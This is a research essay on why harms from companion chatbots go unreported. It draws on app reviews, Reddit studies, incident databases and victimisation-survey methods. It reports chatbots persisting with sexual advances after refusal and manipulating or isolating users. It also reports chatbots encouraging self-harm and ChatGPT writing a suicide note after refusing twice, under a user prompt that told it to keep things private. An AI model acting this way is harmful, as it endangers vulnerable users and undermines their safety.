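# Why harms from companion chatbots go unreported, and what the record on reporting sexual violence suggests

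## What the harms are and how a harm becomes a report

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or sex. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose. Replika and Nomi offer a friend or partner, and Character.AI lets users chat with personas written by other users, from fictional characters to boyfriends. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way, and the term covers that use too. Some users are harmed, and they may tell nobody. Their reasons may resemble the ones that keep many victims of sexual and intimate-partner violence silent, which researchers have studied for decades.

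The wide definition matters for counting harms because a tally that covers only companion apps would miss most of the use, and presumably a good part of the harm. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which 79% had used an AI companion and ChatGPT was by far the preferred one (78%). It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support went to a product marketed for companionship. The type of product still makes a difference. In one test with adolescent mental health emergencies, general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time.

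### Who uses them, and how many

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use one for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. JCOTS gives a combined figure of 14%, apparently by adding the two, which would double-count anyone who does both. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

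Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from May 2026, classifies 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", compared with Pew's 4%. Most of the gap comes from the difference in questions. Elon counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Of these users, a fifth had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those groups are roughly 5% and 2.4% of adult internet users, not far from Pew's figure.

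Figures for teenagers and people in their early twenties run higher and scatter more:

- In spring 2025, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. Michael Robb, presenting the same survey of 1,060 teenagers, put the share who used one for social interaction and relationships at 33%.
- Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and also arrived at 33% who had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported in November.
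- Romantic use is rarer. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, found that 15% of young American adults who already had a human partner regularly chatted with a simulated romantic one. They set beside it a Gallup figure of 10% a month for everyone aged 18 to 28, and concede that an exact rate is hard to pin down.

Part of the variation comes from how people describe themselves. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users and found that only 12% had first come for companionship;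 the most common reason was curiosity about the technology. A survey that asks people whether they have an AI companion will therefore miss many who do, and one that asks whether a chatbot has "harmed" them could miss harms in the same way.

A reasonable working estimate is that a few per cent of American adults use chatbots specifically for companionship. Four per cent would be around ten million people, so even an uncommon harm could affect many of them.

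### Five kinds of harm

JCOTS sorts the harms in the research literature into six classes, mostly by psychological mechanism. Sorting them by what the person harmed would have to tell somebody is more useful for understanding reporting, and gives five kinds.

One harm is sexual or violent output that the user did not want, or that no child should have received. Zhang and colleagues cite documented incidents in which chatbots on character platforms groomed underage users.

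Encouragement of self-harm has drawn the most public attention. A 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl died by suicide after using Character.AI, and JCOTS notes that other deaths have involved general chatbots. The commission also describes a 2026 analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had caused them severe psychological harm. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. These percentages cannot be applied to users in general, because the 19 people came forward after being harmed. Their logs do show that chatbots produce such output, which a complaint without a transcript could not establish.

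Dependence builds slowly. JCOTS describes a six-month interview study in which people started with practical tasks, gradually became intimate with the chatbot, and in some cases became dependent on it and isolated. In Elon's broad group, 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people, and 15% said it made them feel less in touch with reality.

Some users suffer when a company changes or removes a companion they may have had for years. JCOTS lists grief, anxiety and distress among the results. In Elon's group, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot if they no longer could, while 36% said they would not miss it at all. This harm fits awkwardly into most complaint systems because the person reporting it may want more of the product rather than less.

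The last kind of harm is the exposure of intimate records. In Elon's group, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their chats were private. One respondent used AI to vent suicidal feelings because doing so brought no judgment and no action. A leak of that chat log would itself be harmful, and it could also reveal that the user has a companion chatbot. Among the partnered users Willoughby and colleagues surveyed, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it.

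Cause is hard to establish in all five. JCOTS finds little evidence so far for causal claims about whole populations, and people who are already lonely or distressed may seek out chatbots. So a report is a person's account of what happened and what they think caused it. Someone still has to assess that account, which can't happen if the person never reports it.

### From harm to record

To disclose a harm is to tell anyone about it, such as a friend, a therapist or strangers on a forum. A formal report is a disclosure to a body that can act on it, such as the police, a regulator or the company that runs the chatbot. Under-reporting is the gap between the harms that occurred and those that people formally reported.

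Before a harm shows up in anyone's count, four things have to happen.

**The person recognises a wrong.** A teenager who receives an unwanted sexual message will probably know at once that something is wrong. Someone in what JCOTS calls a delusional spiral believes the chatbot's inventions and may not know for months. Dependence can also be hard to recognise. A fifth of Elon's group had asked AI itself whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

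**The person tells someone.** At least one survey of children has measured this. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked 823 chatbot users aged 9 to 17 whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something that they felt wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone their age. Seventeen per cent, about 140 children, said yes. Of these, 33% had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, 53% had not, and 14% preferred not to say. Even if every child who declined to answer had told an adult, the share would be under half. The question left out friends, so the share who told anyone was probably higher. The survey also covered every sort of chatbot and, no doubt, some fairly trivial material.

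**The person tells a body that can act.** A forum post may reach thousands of readers but nobody who can act on it.

**The body that receives the complaint records it.** A company might record a complaint that a companion chatbot has changed as a technical fault, and a police officer might have no category for it. According to JCOTS, commercial chatbots currently lack incident reporting.

The share of harms that end up on record is the product of four conditional probabilities:

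recorded share = P(recognises, if harmed) × P(tells someone, if they recognise it) × P(tells a body that can act, if they tell someone) × P(body records it, if told)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people harmed, 600 see that something wrong has happened, 300 of them tell someone, 60 of those go to a body that can act, and 30 end up in its records. Although at least a fifth of the people get through each step, 97% of those harmed are missing from the records.

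It is easy to go wrong when working backwards from the number of records to the number of people harmed. Thirty records and a recorded share of 0.03 imply 1,000 harmed people. If only one in ten of those who tell someone go on to an authority, instead of one in five, the same 30 records imply 2,000. The estimate is only as reliable as the least certain of the four numbers, and most of them are unknown for chatbots. Trends in records can also mislead. If press coverage of a lawsuit raised recognition from 0.6 to 0.9, records would rise by half, from 30 to 45, even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

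Each probability also has to be measured among people who completed the previous step. Common Sense Media's 33% figure describes children who had already judged the material to be wrong, so multiplying it by a reporting rate for adults with a different complaint would give a meaningless number. The step where most reports are lost will also differ by harm. With dependence, it is probably the early step of recognising the harm. An unwanted sexual message is easy to recognise but may be very hard to mention.

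Real cases don't always follow the sequence. Someone who goes straight to a regulator takes two steps at once, telling someone and telling a body that can act, and the formula still works. It works less well when someone other than the user reports the harm. When a user dies, the family may find the chat log and sue. OpenAI alone faced five wrongful death suits by November 2025, according to JCOTS. Deaths are therefore likely to be over-represented in any record, compared with harms that only the user knows about. The formula also leaves out duplicate and mistaken reports, which raise the count.

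### Why compare with sexual and intimate-partner violence

Although a companion chatbot is a product, the reasons people don't report harm from one are closer to the reasons they don't report sexual and intimate-partner violence than to the reasons they don't report faulty goods. Shame and attachment rarely stop anyone from complaining about a household appliance. To report sexual or intimate-partner violence, victims have to describe their sexual or emotional life to a stranger. They were often attached to the person responsible, and may still be.

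Sexual violence is also a practical comparison because researchers have measured it in two independent ways. Police and other bodies count the reports they receive. In victimisation surveys, researchers ask a sample of the population what happened to them, whether or not they reported it, and often ask why those who didn't report chose not to. Comparing the two gives an estimate of under-reporting that complaints alone can't provide. Comparing how these harms are reported does not imply that they are equally grave.

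Three reasons people don't report sexual violence may also apply to harms from chatbots: stigma, fear of reprisal and distrust. Stigma can attach to having been harmed or to having a chatbot companion at all, and a user can feel the second kind before anything has gone wrong. Fear of reprisal is fear of harm that someone will inflict because of the report. For a chatbot user, that could mean public ridicule, or losing the companion because the company closes the account. Distrust is the expectation that whoever receives the report will disbelieve it, mishandle it or do nothing.

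These causes probably prevent reports at different points. Stigma can stop a person from telling even a friend, whereas someone who distrusts the police can still tell friends or post on a forum. People may also stay silent without any of the three causes, because they didn't think they had been wronged or didn't know that anyone takes such reports, so a low count is not in itself evidence of shame, fear or distrust.

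## Finding where users already tell of harm

Many people have already described being harmed by a chatbot, but seldom to anyone whose job is to collect such accounts. They write one-star reviews, post on forums under a pseudonym, talk to a reporter or hire a lawyer. A few tell a therapist. Others tell only the chatbot, and a relative finds the conversation later. Each outlet attracts different people with different complaints, so a count from any one of them reflects who feels able to speak there as well as how much harm occurs.

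### App-store reviews

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language Google Play reviews of Replika posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short reviews because they lacked context, and reviews longer than 68 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to save money. Software then picked out the 35,105 remaining reviews with a negative tone. The language model GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. The researchers read all 1,040 and kept 800.

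In 177 of the 800 reviews, the chatbot persisted after the user objected. In 106 it sent or asked for unwanted photos, and in 93 the reviewer thought the advances were meant to sell subscriptions. Another 85 described safety tools that hadn't worked. One user had set Replika to act as a brother to prevent flirting, but it still flirted. The largest group, 317 reviews, gave too little detail to classify.

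A review takes a minute to write and needs no evidence. It also lets people describe an embarrassing experience as a product fault, which is presumably easier than telling someone about it face to face. Many reviewers asked the developers directly to fix the problem. The company can read these reviews, but posting one does not open a case with anyone.

Reviews leave out people who delete the app without comment, and probably many who are attached to their companion and don't want to give it one star. The study's filters removed more complaints. A fond review that mentioned an unwanted advance could fail the test for negative tone, and the long reviews they removed probably included some of the fullest accounts. The researchers checked every review the model flagged but not the roughly 34,000 others. The model's labels had agreed well with human readers' labels on a test set of 500, so it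 probably missed some complaints but not most.

In app reviews, reports of harassment can also be outnumbered by complaints about technical problems such as crashes. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined Google Play reviews of five companion apps, including Nomi and Replika, and found that performance problems came up more than any other behaviour it looked for, partly because people use bad reviews to ask for technical support.

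### Why 2.3% is not a rate of harm

Dividing 800 by 35,105 gives 2.3%, and it is tempting to read this as the share of Replika users whom the chatbot harassed. But the 35,105 are negative reviews, and other denominators are just as easy to find:

| The 800 complaints as a share of | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 35,105 | 2.3% |
| All reviews of suitable length | 102,585 | 0.8% |
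| All English reviews collected | 154,315 | 0.5% |
| Registered users, October 2024 | more than 10 million | less than 0.01% |

None of these figures is a rate of harm. The first three describe what reviewers write about. The last is a proportion of users, but it counts only those whose reviews remained after filtering.

The 2.3% can also change when the amount of harassment doesn't. The other 34,305 negative reviews were about something else. If a bad update had doubled those complaints, the share would have fallen to 1.2%, or 800 out of 69,410.

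Estimating the number of harassed users from reviews would require knowing how likely a harassed user is to write one, and nobody has measured that. Ignoring the study's filters, 800 complaints would mean 8,000 harassed users if one in ten wrote a review, and 80,000 if one in 100 did.

The monthly figures are more useful, because reviewers' habits alone can't easily explain a sudden change. Harassment complaints peaked at 2.97% of reviews around December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars, and fell after it restricted sexual features early in 2023. Hostile press coverage in the same months may also have affected what people wrote about. Still, the timing suggests that reviews can reveal a change in a product, even though they can't measure how many people it harms.

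### Pseudonymous forums

Forum posts are longer than reviews and often come with evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, used r/replika, a community on the discussion site Reddit where users post screenshots of their chats. They downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, and extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and the language model GPT-4o coded the rest. Together they identified harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 10,371 excerpts, or 29.3%, and sorted it into six categories:

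- **Harassment and violence (34.3% of harmful cases).** Almost half of this was sexual misconduct, such as advances that continued after the user had said no.
- **Relational transgression (25.9%).** The chatbot ignored the user's distress, tried to control or manipulate the user, or claimed to have been unfaithful.
- **Misinformation (18.7%).** This includes false statements about the world and about the chatbot itself.
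- **Verbal abuse and hate (9.4%).**
- **Substance abuse and self-harm (7.4%).** The chatbot encouraged these or made light of them.
- **Privacy violations (4.1%).** In most of the examples, the chatbot implied that it was watching the user.

The 29.3% is a share of screenshots that people chose to post. People post what is shocking or funny, which pushes the figure up, and hold back what embarrasses them, which pushes it down. The average user contributed about three and a half excerpts, so one unhappy person can appear several times. The study also counted harmful behaviour whether or not it harmed anyone. One example of misinformation is a Replika message calling the French Open a golf tournament, and some users gave the chatbot imaginary weapons to see what it would do.

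The machine coding probably inflated the total as well. The two researchers found harmful content in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 22.7%. If the other excerpts were like that random sample, the total would be about 8,000 instead of 10,371. The gap is too large to be chance, so GPT-4o seems to have had a lower threshold for harm than the researchers did.

The study does establish the range of things that go wrong, and it includes the chatbot's own words. A complaint form that offered only "offensive content" and "technical fault" would have no category for a companion that threatens to leave.

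In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues from two Danish universities and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology read the same forum more closely. They collected 1,993 posts in May 2024 and analysed 111 of them along with 4,401 comments, stopping when new posts raised no new themes. They chose Reddit because most people there use pseudonyms and might speak more freely. Much of the distress they found followed software updates. Companions forgot users' names, turned cold or announced a break-up, often enough that the community called the aftermath "Post Update Blues".

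Pseudonyms didn't remove all inhibition. Some users had begun to censor what they told Replika itself because they feared judgement or future laws, and what they never type can't appear in a screenshot. The company's chief executive often joined discussions in the forum, and some users suspected the company of removing posts that named rival apps, although one who asked was told that a bot meant to block advertising had done it. Users also passed on tips such as typing "STOP", voting a response down or choosing gentler words, and someone whose problem goes away after such advice has less reason to report it to anybody else.

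A forum's purpose affects what people say there, and a group formed around affection for AI partners is an awkward place to complain about one. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community about AI companionship. It found no mention of harm in 71.0% of them, emotional dependency or addiction in 9.5%, and confusion about reality in 4.6%. Only 0.7% of posts described hiding the relationship from a human partner, while 4.1% described a partner who knew. Hidden relationships therefore made up about one in seven of the posts describing either situation, half the 30% that Willoughby and colleagues found by asking partnered users directly. The populations differ, but one would expect a gap in this direction if people with a secret post less.

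Elsewhere on Reddit, much of the discussion would look like customer service at a glance. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted 3,292 posts about companion AI by topic. Technical issues made up 31%, and platform rules and changes, including censorship and removed content, made up 26%. Another 17% concerned users' behaviour and its personal consequences, including addiction and separation. Going by Henriksen and colleagues' findings, some of the posts about updates were probably about losing a companion.

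Similarly, EU surveys have found that victims of sexual violence tell friends far more often than they tell the police or other officials. For chatbot users, strangers on a forum seem to do some of what friends do. They believe the story, or at least recognise it, and can't impose official consequences. But a friend knows who the victim is, can notice that she is getting worse and can go with her to a doctor or the police. A stranger replying to a pseudonym can do little of this. Researchers can read a forum post years later, whereas a conversation between friends normally leaves no record. Nobody has yet asked a sample of harmed chatbot users both whom they told informally and whom they told officially, so the size of the gap between the two is unknown.

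### Other apps, languages and users

The three most detailed studies all concern Replika, mostly before 2024, and two of them use the same forum. But users of other products make similar complaints. In the interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), for example, users of Nomi and other companions described sexual and violent content they had not asked for.

The best recent evidence outside English is in Chinese. In April 2026, five Chinese state agencies issued rules for chatbots that simulate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. By the time the rules took effect on July 15, several large providers had restricted or withdrawn user-created companions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, through 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Users tried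 to save or rebuild their companions, but often found that the old chat records did not bring back the familiar personality. They also compared how companies had applied the rules and argued over whether to blame the government or the provider.

So people in a very different setting also speak publicly about losing a companion, and there the loss became a collective dispute. The study can't show how common such distress is, and was not meant to. Its search terms were connected with the shutdowns, so the search would rarely have turned up reports of harassment or bad advice.

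Yuan and colleagues also describe RedNote's users as mostly urban and born after 1995, and *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of a Chinese-language community for human–AI romance, puts the platform's ratio of men to women at about 3 to 7. Replika's main users, by contrast, are young men, according to research cited by Namvarpour and colleagues. Neither Namvarpour and colleagues nor Henriksen and colleagues had data on the age or gender of the people whose words they analysed, so it is unclear whether men complain less than women about the same treatment. Older users are close to invisible in this material, since an older person who uses a companion app but has never posted on Reddit would not appear in any of these studies.

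### News reports, lawsuits and incident databases

Someone who talks to a journalist or sues has usually suffered something severe, or is speaking for a person who died. A reporter can check the story and sometimes withhold a name. A lawyer can handle the complaint and bring several families together. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI at once, alleging harms ranging from dependency to suicide. Counts based on press reports and lawsuits leave out people who have no lawyer or don't want publicity, and anyone whose harm built up too slowly to make a story.

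Incident databases, which are public catalogues of events in which an AI system allegedly did harm, include these same cases. They seem to be the closest thing to an official count. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined three of them: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Of the 9,705 entries, 7,027 came from the OECD monitor. The study used a news article to represent each entry.

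Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a harm enters an incident database only if someone recognises and reports it, a record of it survives, and the database picks up the report and accepts it as within scope. A shocking output that spreads on social media meets these conditions easily, whereas a slow or private harm may meet none of them. A small group of 123 named contributors supplied 84% of all submissions to the AI Incident Database.

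Mengesha and colleagues tested two databases on the question of how often chatbots in the United States encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, the AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were articles about a general pattern. Two of those articles mentioned such large numbers that the estimated count of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. Three cases remained after the researchers removed general articles and duplicates.

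The OECD monitor easily produces duplicates because its software groups news articles within a four-day window. If a death makes the news in one month and the resulting lawsuit does so months later, the monitor can list them as two events.

The databases that count some cases repeatedly also miss nearly all the others. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues calculated that chatbots responded badly to suicidal users in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. Most of those responses may have injured nobody, and for their estimate they assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, so dividing six cases by 4 million would not give a reporting rate. But it is hard to believe that so many bad responses led to only a handful of serious harms.

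An entry may also involve no harmed user. The AI Incident Database includes a STAT essay, *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), in which a data privacy campaigner posed as a patient on antidepressants. She talked to a "Therapist" character on Character.AI until it encouraged her to ignore her psychiatrist and taper off the medication. The essay is good evidence of what the product could do, but a count of victims has to exclude it.

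*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that relying on media reports over-represents large, English-speaking companies. A small companion app could harm many people before a newspaper reported on it.

Reports of harm to children almost always come from adults. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 child-related incidents from the same three databases, and every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, rather than from a child. The study adds that dependency and other slow harms rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. Children sometimes speak for themselves elsewhere. Of the 800 Replika reviews that complained of harassment, 21 came from people who said they were minors.

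### Therapists, relatives and the chat log

A therapist seems a natural person to tell, since the conversation is confidential and the patient is already there to talk about distress. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But case notes only capture people in treatment who mentioned the chatbot to a clinician who wrote it down.

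Sophie Rottenberg had a therapist, a best friend, and a father who is a psychologist and studies depression, but none of them knew that she was suicidal, as MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts. She was 29 and a former public health policy analyst. In the autumn of 2024 she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, with anxiety and poor sleep that developed into depression. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

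Laura Reiley searched her daughter's text messages, search history and journals for an explanation, according to the television station WKBW. The ChatGPT log was found only about six months after the death. In RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*, Reiley says her daughter's best friend had asked to look at the laptop for "one more thing" and found the log by chance.

The chat log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Rottenberg had used ChatGPT mostly for recipes, cover letters and puppy names, but she had also given it a prompt, popular on Reddit, that had it act as a therapist called Harry. WKBW reports that the prompt included instructions not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot still suggested a therapist and a crisis line. It also wrote a suicide note for her after refusing twice.

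Harry was a confidant on a general chatbot, not a romantic partner, so the case can't show how embarrassment about an AI lover affects what people disclose. Reiley thinks her daughter, Rottenberg, was ashamed of her mental health, having always been successful. She also believes that without the chatbot, other people would have learned more about her daughter's distress. That may be right, but nobody can test it, and Rottenberg might have stayed silent anyway.

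The case became public through a series of accidents. The friend asked to see the laptop, and the log was still on it. Reiley, a journalist, described what they found in an essay for *The New York Times*. The AI Incident Database built its entry from that essay and an article in *The Times* of London. The parents decided not to sue, so a tally of lawsuits would not include the case. Families who can't open a phone, or who never think to look for chatbot conversations, may not learn there was anything to report.

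Living users can hand over their own logs, as they did for Moore and colleagues' study, the 19-person analysis that JCOTS describes. The researchers recruited participants through a survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists. They excluded eight logs that were not in English, a large number compared with the 19 they used.

Their sample also shows how one person can be counted more than once. Some of the 19 had already appeared in prominent news stories, and many gave interviews for a separate study. One man could therefore appear in a newspaper article, an incident database, a support group's membership, a log analysis and an interview study, and anyone who added up those sources would count him five times. Duplicates are hard to remove because researchers protect people by taking out names and altering quotations, which are the details needed to match the accounts.

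The companies hold by far the largest collection of such conversations. OpenAI has said that in any given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. MPR News puts this at more than 1.35 million people a week, assuming 900 million users. These people have told a chatbot about their distress, which is different from reporting that a chatbot harmed them. Some of the logs will contain harms that the user never mentioned to anyone else, but outsiders can't search the logs unless the company, the user or a relative provides access.

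## Estimating how much goes unreported

Reviews, forum posts and lawsuits come from people who spoke up. To learn about everyone else, researchers have to ask them, as criminologists have done for violence since the early 1970s through victimisation surveys.

The methods of these surveys are more useful than their reporting rates, which in recent surveys range from 6.1% to 60.8%. If we used one of these rates to scale up a count of chatbot complaints, the result would depend mostly on which survey we chose.

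### How a victimisation survey works

The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) is a good model, partly because its statisticians document its faults. Fisher and Gross (2025) distinguish three versions since 1972, the latest in use since 2024. Interviewers contact randomly chosen addresses, try to interview everyone there aged 12 or older, and return every six months for three and a half years. The survey covers about 240,000 people in a typical year (Tapp and Coen, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, 2025).

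The interview starts with short screening questions that jog people's memories with examples of places, weapons and kinds of offender. Each "yes" leads to a detailed report on what happened, who did it, whether the police found out and, if they didn't, why not. Statisticians use these details to decide whether the incident was a crime and, if so, which one. They then weight the answers so that the sample represents the country. In 2024, each person who answered the older questionnaire represented about 2,600 people.

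The reporting rate comes entirely from these answers:

share reported = victimisations the police learned of ÷ all victimisations that respondents described

A victimisation is one crime against one person, so two attacks on the same person count as two victimisations. A victimisation counts as reported even if someone else, such as a neighbour or a teacher, called the police.

This calculation doesn't need police records, which is an advantage because they cover different people and offences from the NCVS. The survey leaves out children under 12, people in prisons or nursing homes, homeless people and tourists, all of whom can appear in the FBI's figures (Lohr, 2025, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*). It also defines sexual assault more broadly than the FBI does.

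A victim who tells neither the police nor the interviewer is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the reporting rate. If the same shame keeps victims from telling either, the survey will undercount violence and overstate the share of it that victims report.

### A rate that halved in a year

According to Tapp and Coen, the police learned of 46.0% of rapes and sexual assaults in the 2023 survey and 23.6% in the 2024 survey. The estimate fell by about half in one year, so a single year's figure is not a reliable guide to the reporting rate in other years.

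Much of the trouble is that few respondents describe these crimes. The 2024 survey found that 0.14% of people had been victims during the year. Of the 109,341 people who answered the older questionnaire, that is probably no more than about 150, and the reporting rate rests on their answers alone. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. It was 8.15 percentage points in 2023 and 7.07 in 2024. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval:

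- 2023: 46.0% ± 16.0 points, or 30% to 62%
- 2024: 23.6% ± 13.9 points, or 10% to 37%

For the change between the years, the two errors combine:

√(8.15² + 7.07²) ≈ 10.8 points

The drop of 22.4 points is therefore 2.08 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. Tapp and Coen mark it as statistically significant, and it is. But the interval for the drop runs from about 1 point to 44, so reporting may have collapsed or barely moved. (This sum treats the two years as separate samples. Some households took part in both, so it is approximate.)

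Another reason to be wary of the fall in rape reporting is that, between the same two surveys, the share of robberies reported to the police rose from 42.4% to 73.4%. It is hard to see why victims would report robberies so much more often but rapes so much less. A table with dozens of comparisons will contain some large swings that are mostly due to chance. For a rare harm, an average over several years is safer than a single year's figure.

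### What the redesigned questions found

For the 2024 survey, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which is responsible for the NCVS, randomly gave half of the sampled households the old questionnaire and the other half a redesigned one. Any difference between the halves should therefore come from the questionnaire or from chance, not from differences in crime. Newsroom America's *Justice Department Releases First Victimization Estimates From Redesigned National Crime Victimization Survey* (2026) reported that the Bureau released its first comparison of the two in October 2026.

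The old questionnaire produced an estimate of 560,890 rapes and sexual assaults. The new one produced 910,530, the figure given by Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. That is 62% more, from the same country in the same year. The published standard errors are 98,768 and 138,359, so a simple test of the difference is

(910,530 − 560,890) ÷ √(98,768² + 138,359²) ≈ 2.06

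If the two halves are independent samples, this is also just above 1.96, so the difference is statistically significant. But its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 16,000 to 683,000 extra victimisations.

Truman and Tapp warn that estimates from the two questionnaires are not comparable. This matters most for trends, because joining the old series to the new one would make crime appear to surge because the questionnaire changed. Comparing the two halves of the 2024 sample measures only the effect of that change.

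The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, noticed that the gap between the questionnaires was generally larger for crimes that victims often don't report. The violent crimes fit this well:

| Crime, 2024 | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | Difference | Share reported to police (old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape and sexual assault | 560,890 | 910,530 | +62% | 23.6% |
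| Simple assault | 4,126,640 | 5,372,740 | +30% | 40.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,341,950 | 1,297,010 | −3% | 69.1% |
| Robbery | 642,150 | 626,420 | −2% | 73.4% |

The small falls for robbery and aggravated assault are well within sampling error. Car theft doesn't fit the pattern, because its estimate was 42% higher with the new questionnaire even though victims report about three quarters of car thefts.

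The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Update on the NCVS Instrument Redesign* (2022) shows the survey's old and new questions side by side. In the old version, respondents were first told that forced or unwanted sexual acts are often hard to talk about. They were then asked whether anyone had forced or coerced them into "unwanted sexual activity", with prompts for strangers, casual acquaintances and people they knew well. The word "rape" appeared in a separate list of attacks, after baseball bats, frying pans and thrown bottles.

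**The new questions.** These are behaviourally specific, which means that they describe an act instead of naming a crime or category. In the 2022 version, the interviewer explains what sexual contact includes and then asks, one at a time, whether in the past six months anyone:

- touched, grabbed or kissed sexual parts of the respondent's body against their will, or tried to;
- used force to get sexual contact, such as holding the respondent down, or tried or threatened to;
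- threatened to hurt the respondent or someone close to them if they refused;
- had or attempted sexual contact while the respondent was unconscious, asleep, or too drunk or high to consent.

A woman who would not call what happened to her rape, and who remembers no force, may still answer yes if a survey asks whether she was asleep. Rape without overt force is common. A recent EU survey found that women were almost twice as likely to be raped through coercion or when they were unable to refuse as through overt physical force.

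*National Crime Victimization Survey Redesign* (Edwards, Cantor and colleagues, 2023) describes changes beyond the wording. The redesign split long lists of examples into separate yes-or-no questions. Interviewers asked extra follow-up questions, and the answers determined which part of the incident report came next. The rules for classifying crimes also changed. The new incident report asks about victims who were unable to consent, whom the old one did not explicitly mention, so part of the increase may reflect broader coverage rather than better recall.

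An earlier field test with about 6,900 people had also found increases. The new questionnaire drew 50% more "yes" answers to the screening questions, which Edwards and colleagues attributed mainly to asking more of the questions separately. Reports of rape and sexual assault also rose, but the sample was too small for the rise to be statistically significant. Nobody knows how much of the 62% came from describing acts.

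The field test also showed that more "yes" answers can mean more mistakes. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the test produced a very high rate of attempted car thefts, including ambiguous incidents. The Bureau planned extra questions to clarify such incidents. It is unclear whether the same problem explains the high car-theft figure in 2024.

A reporting rate therefore depends on how many victimisations the survey detects. The old questionnaire's 23.6% means that the police learned of about 132,000 victimisations. If, as an extreme case, they had learned of none of the additional 350,000 or so that the new questionnaire found, the share reported would be 132,000 out of 910,530, or 14.5%, even though no victim had acted differently.

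### The EU survey

In March 2026, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published the full results of the *EU Gender-based Violence Survey*, which it ran jointly with the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE). The survey draws on 114,023 interviews with women from all 27 member states. National statistical offices ran the survey in 18 countries, and Italy supplied data from its own surveys. The other eight countries chose not to take part, so FRA and EIGE ran it there themselves. The interviews ran from September 2020 to March 2024.

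Interviewers asked women about specific acts rather than whether they had experienced "violence". Otherwise, the results would depend on every respondent having the same idea of what violence is, which is an even bigger problem in 27 countries than in one. The survey teams also used trained female interviewers and worded the questions carefully to help women feel comfortable answering. FRA and EIGE still think the true rates of violence are probably much higher than those they found.

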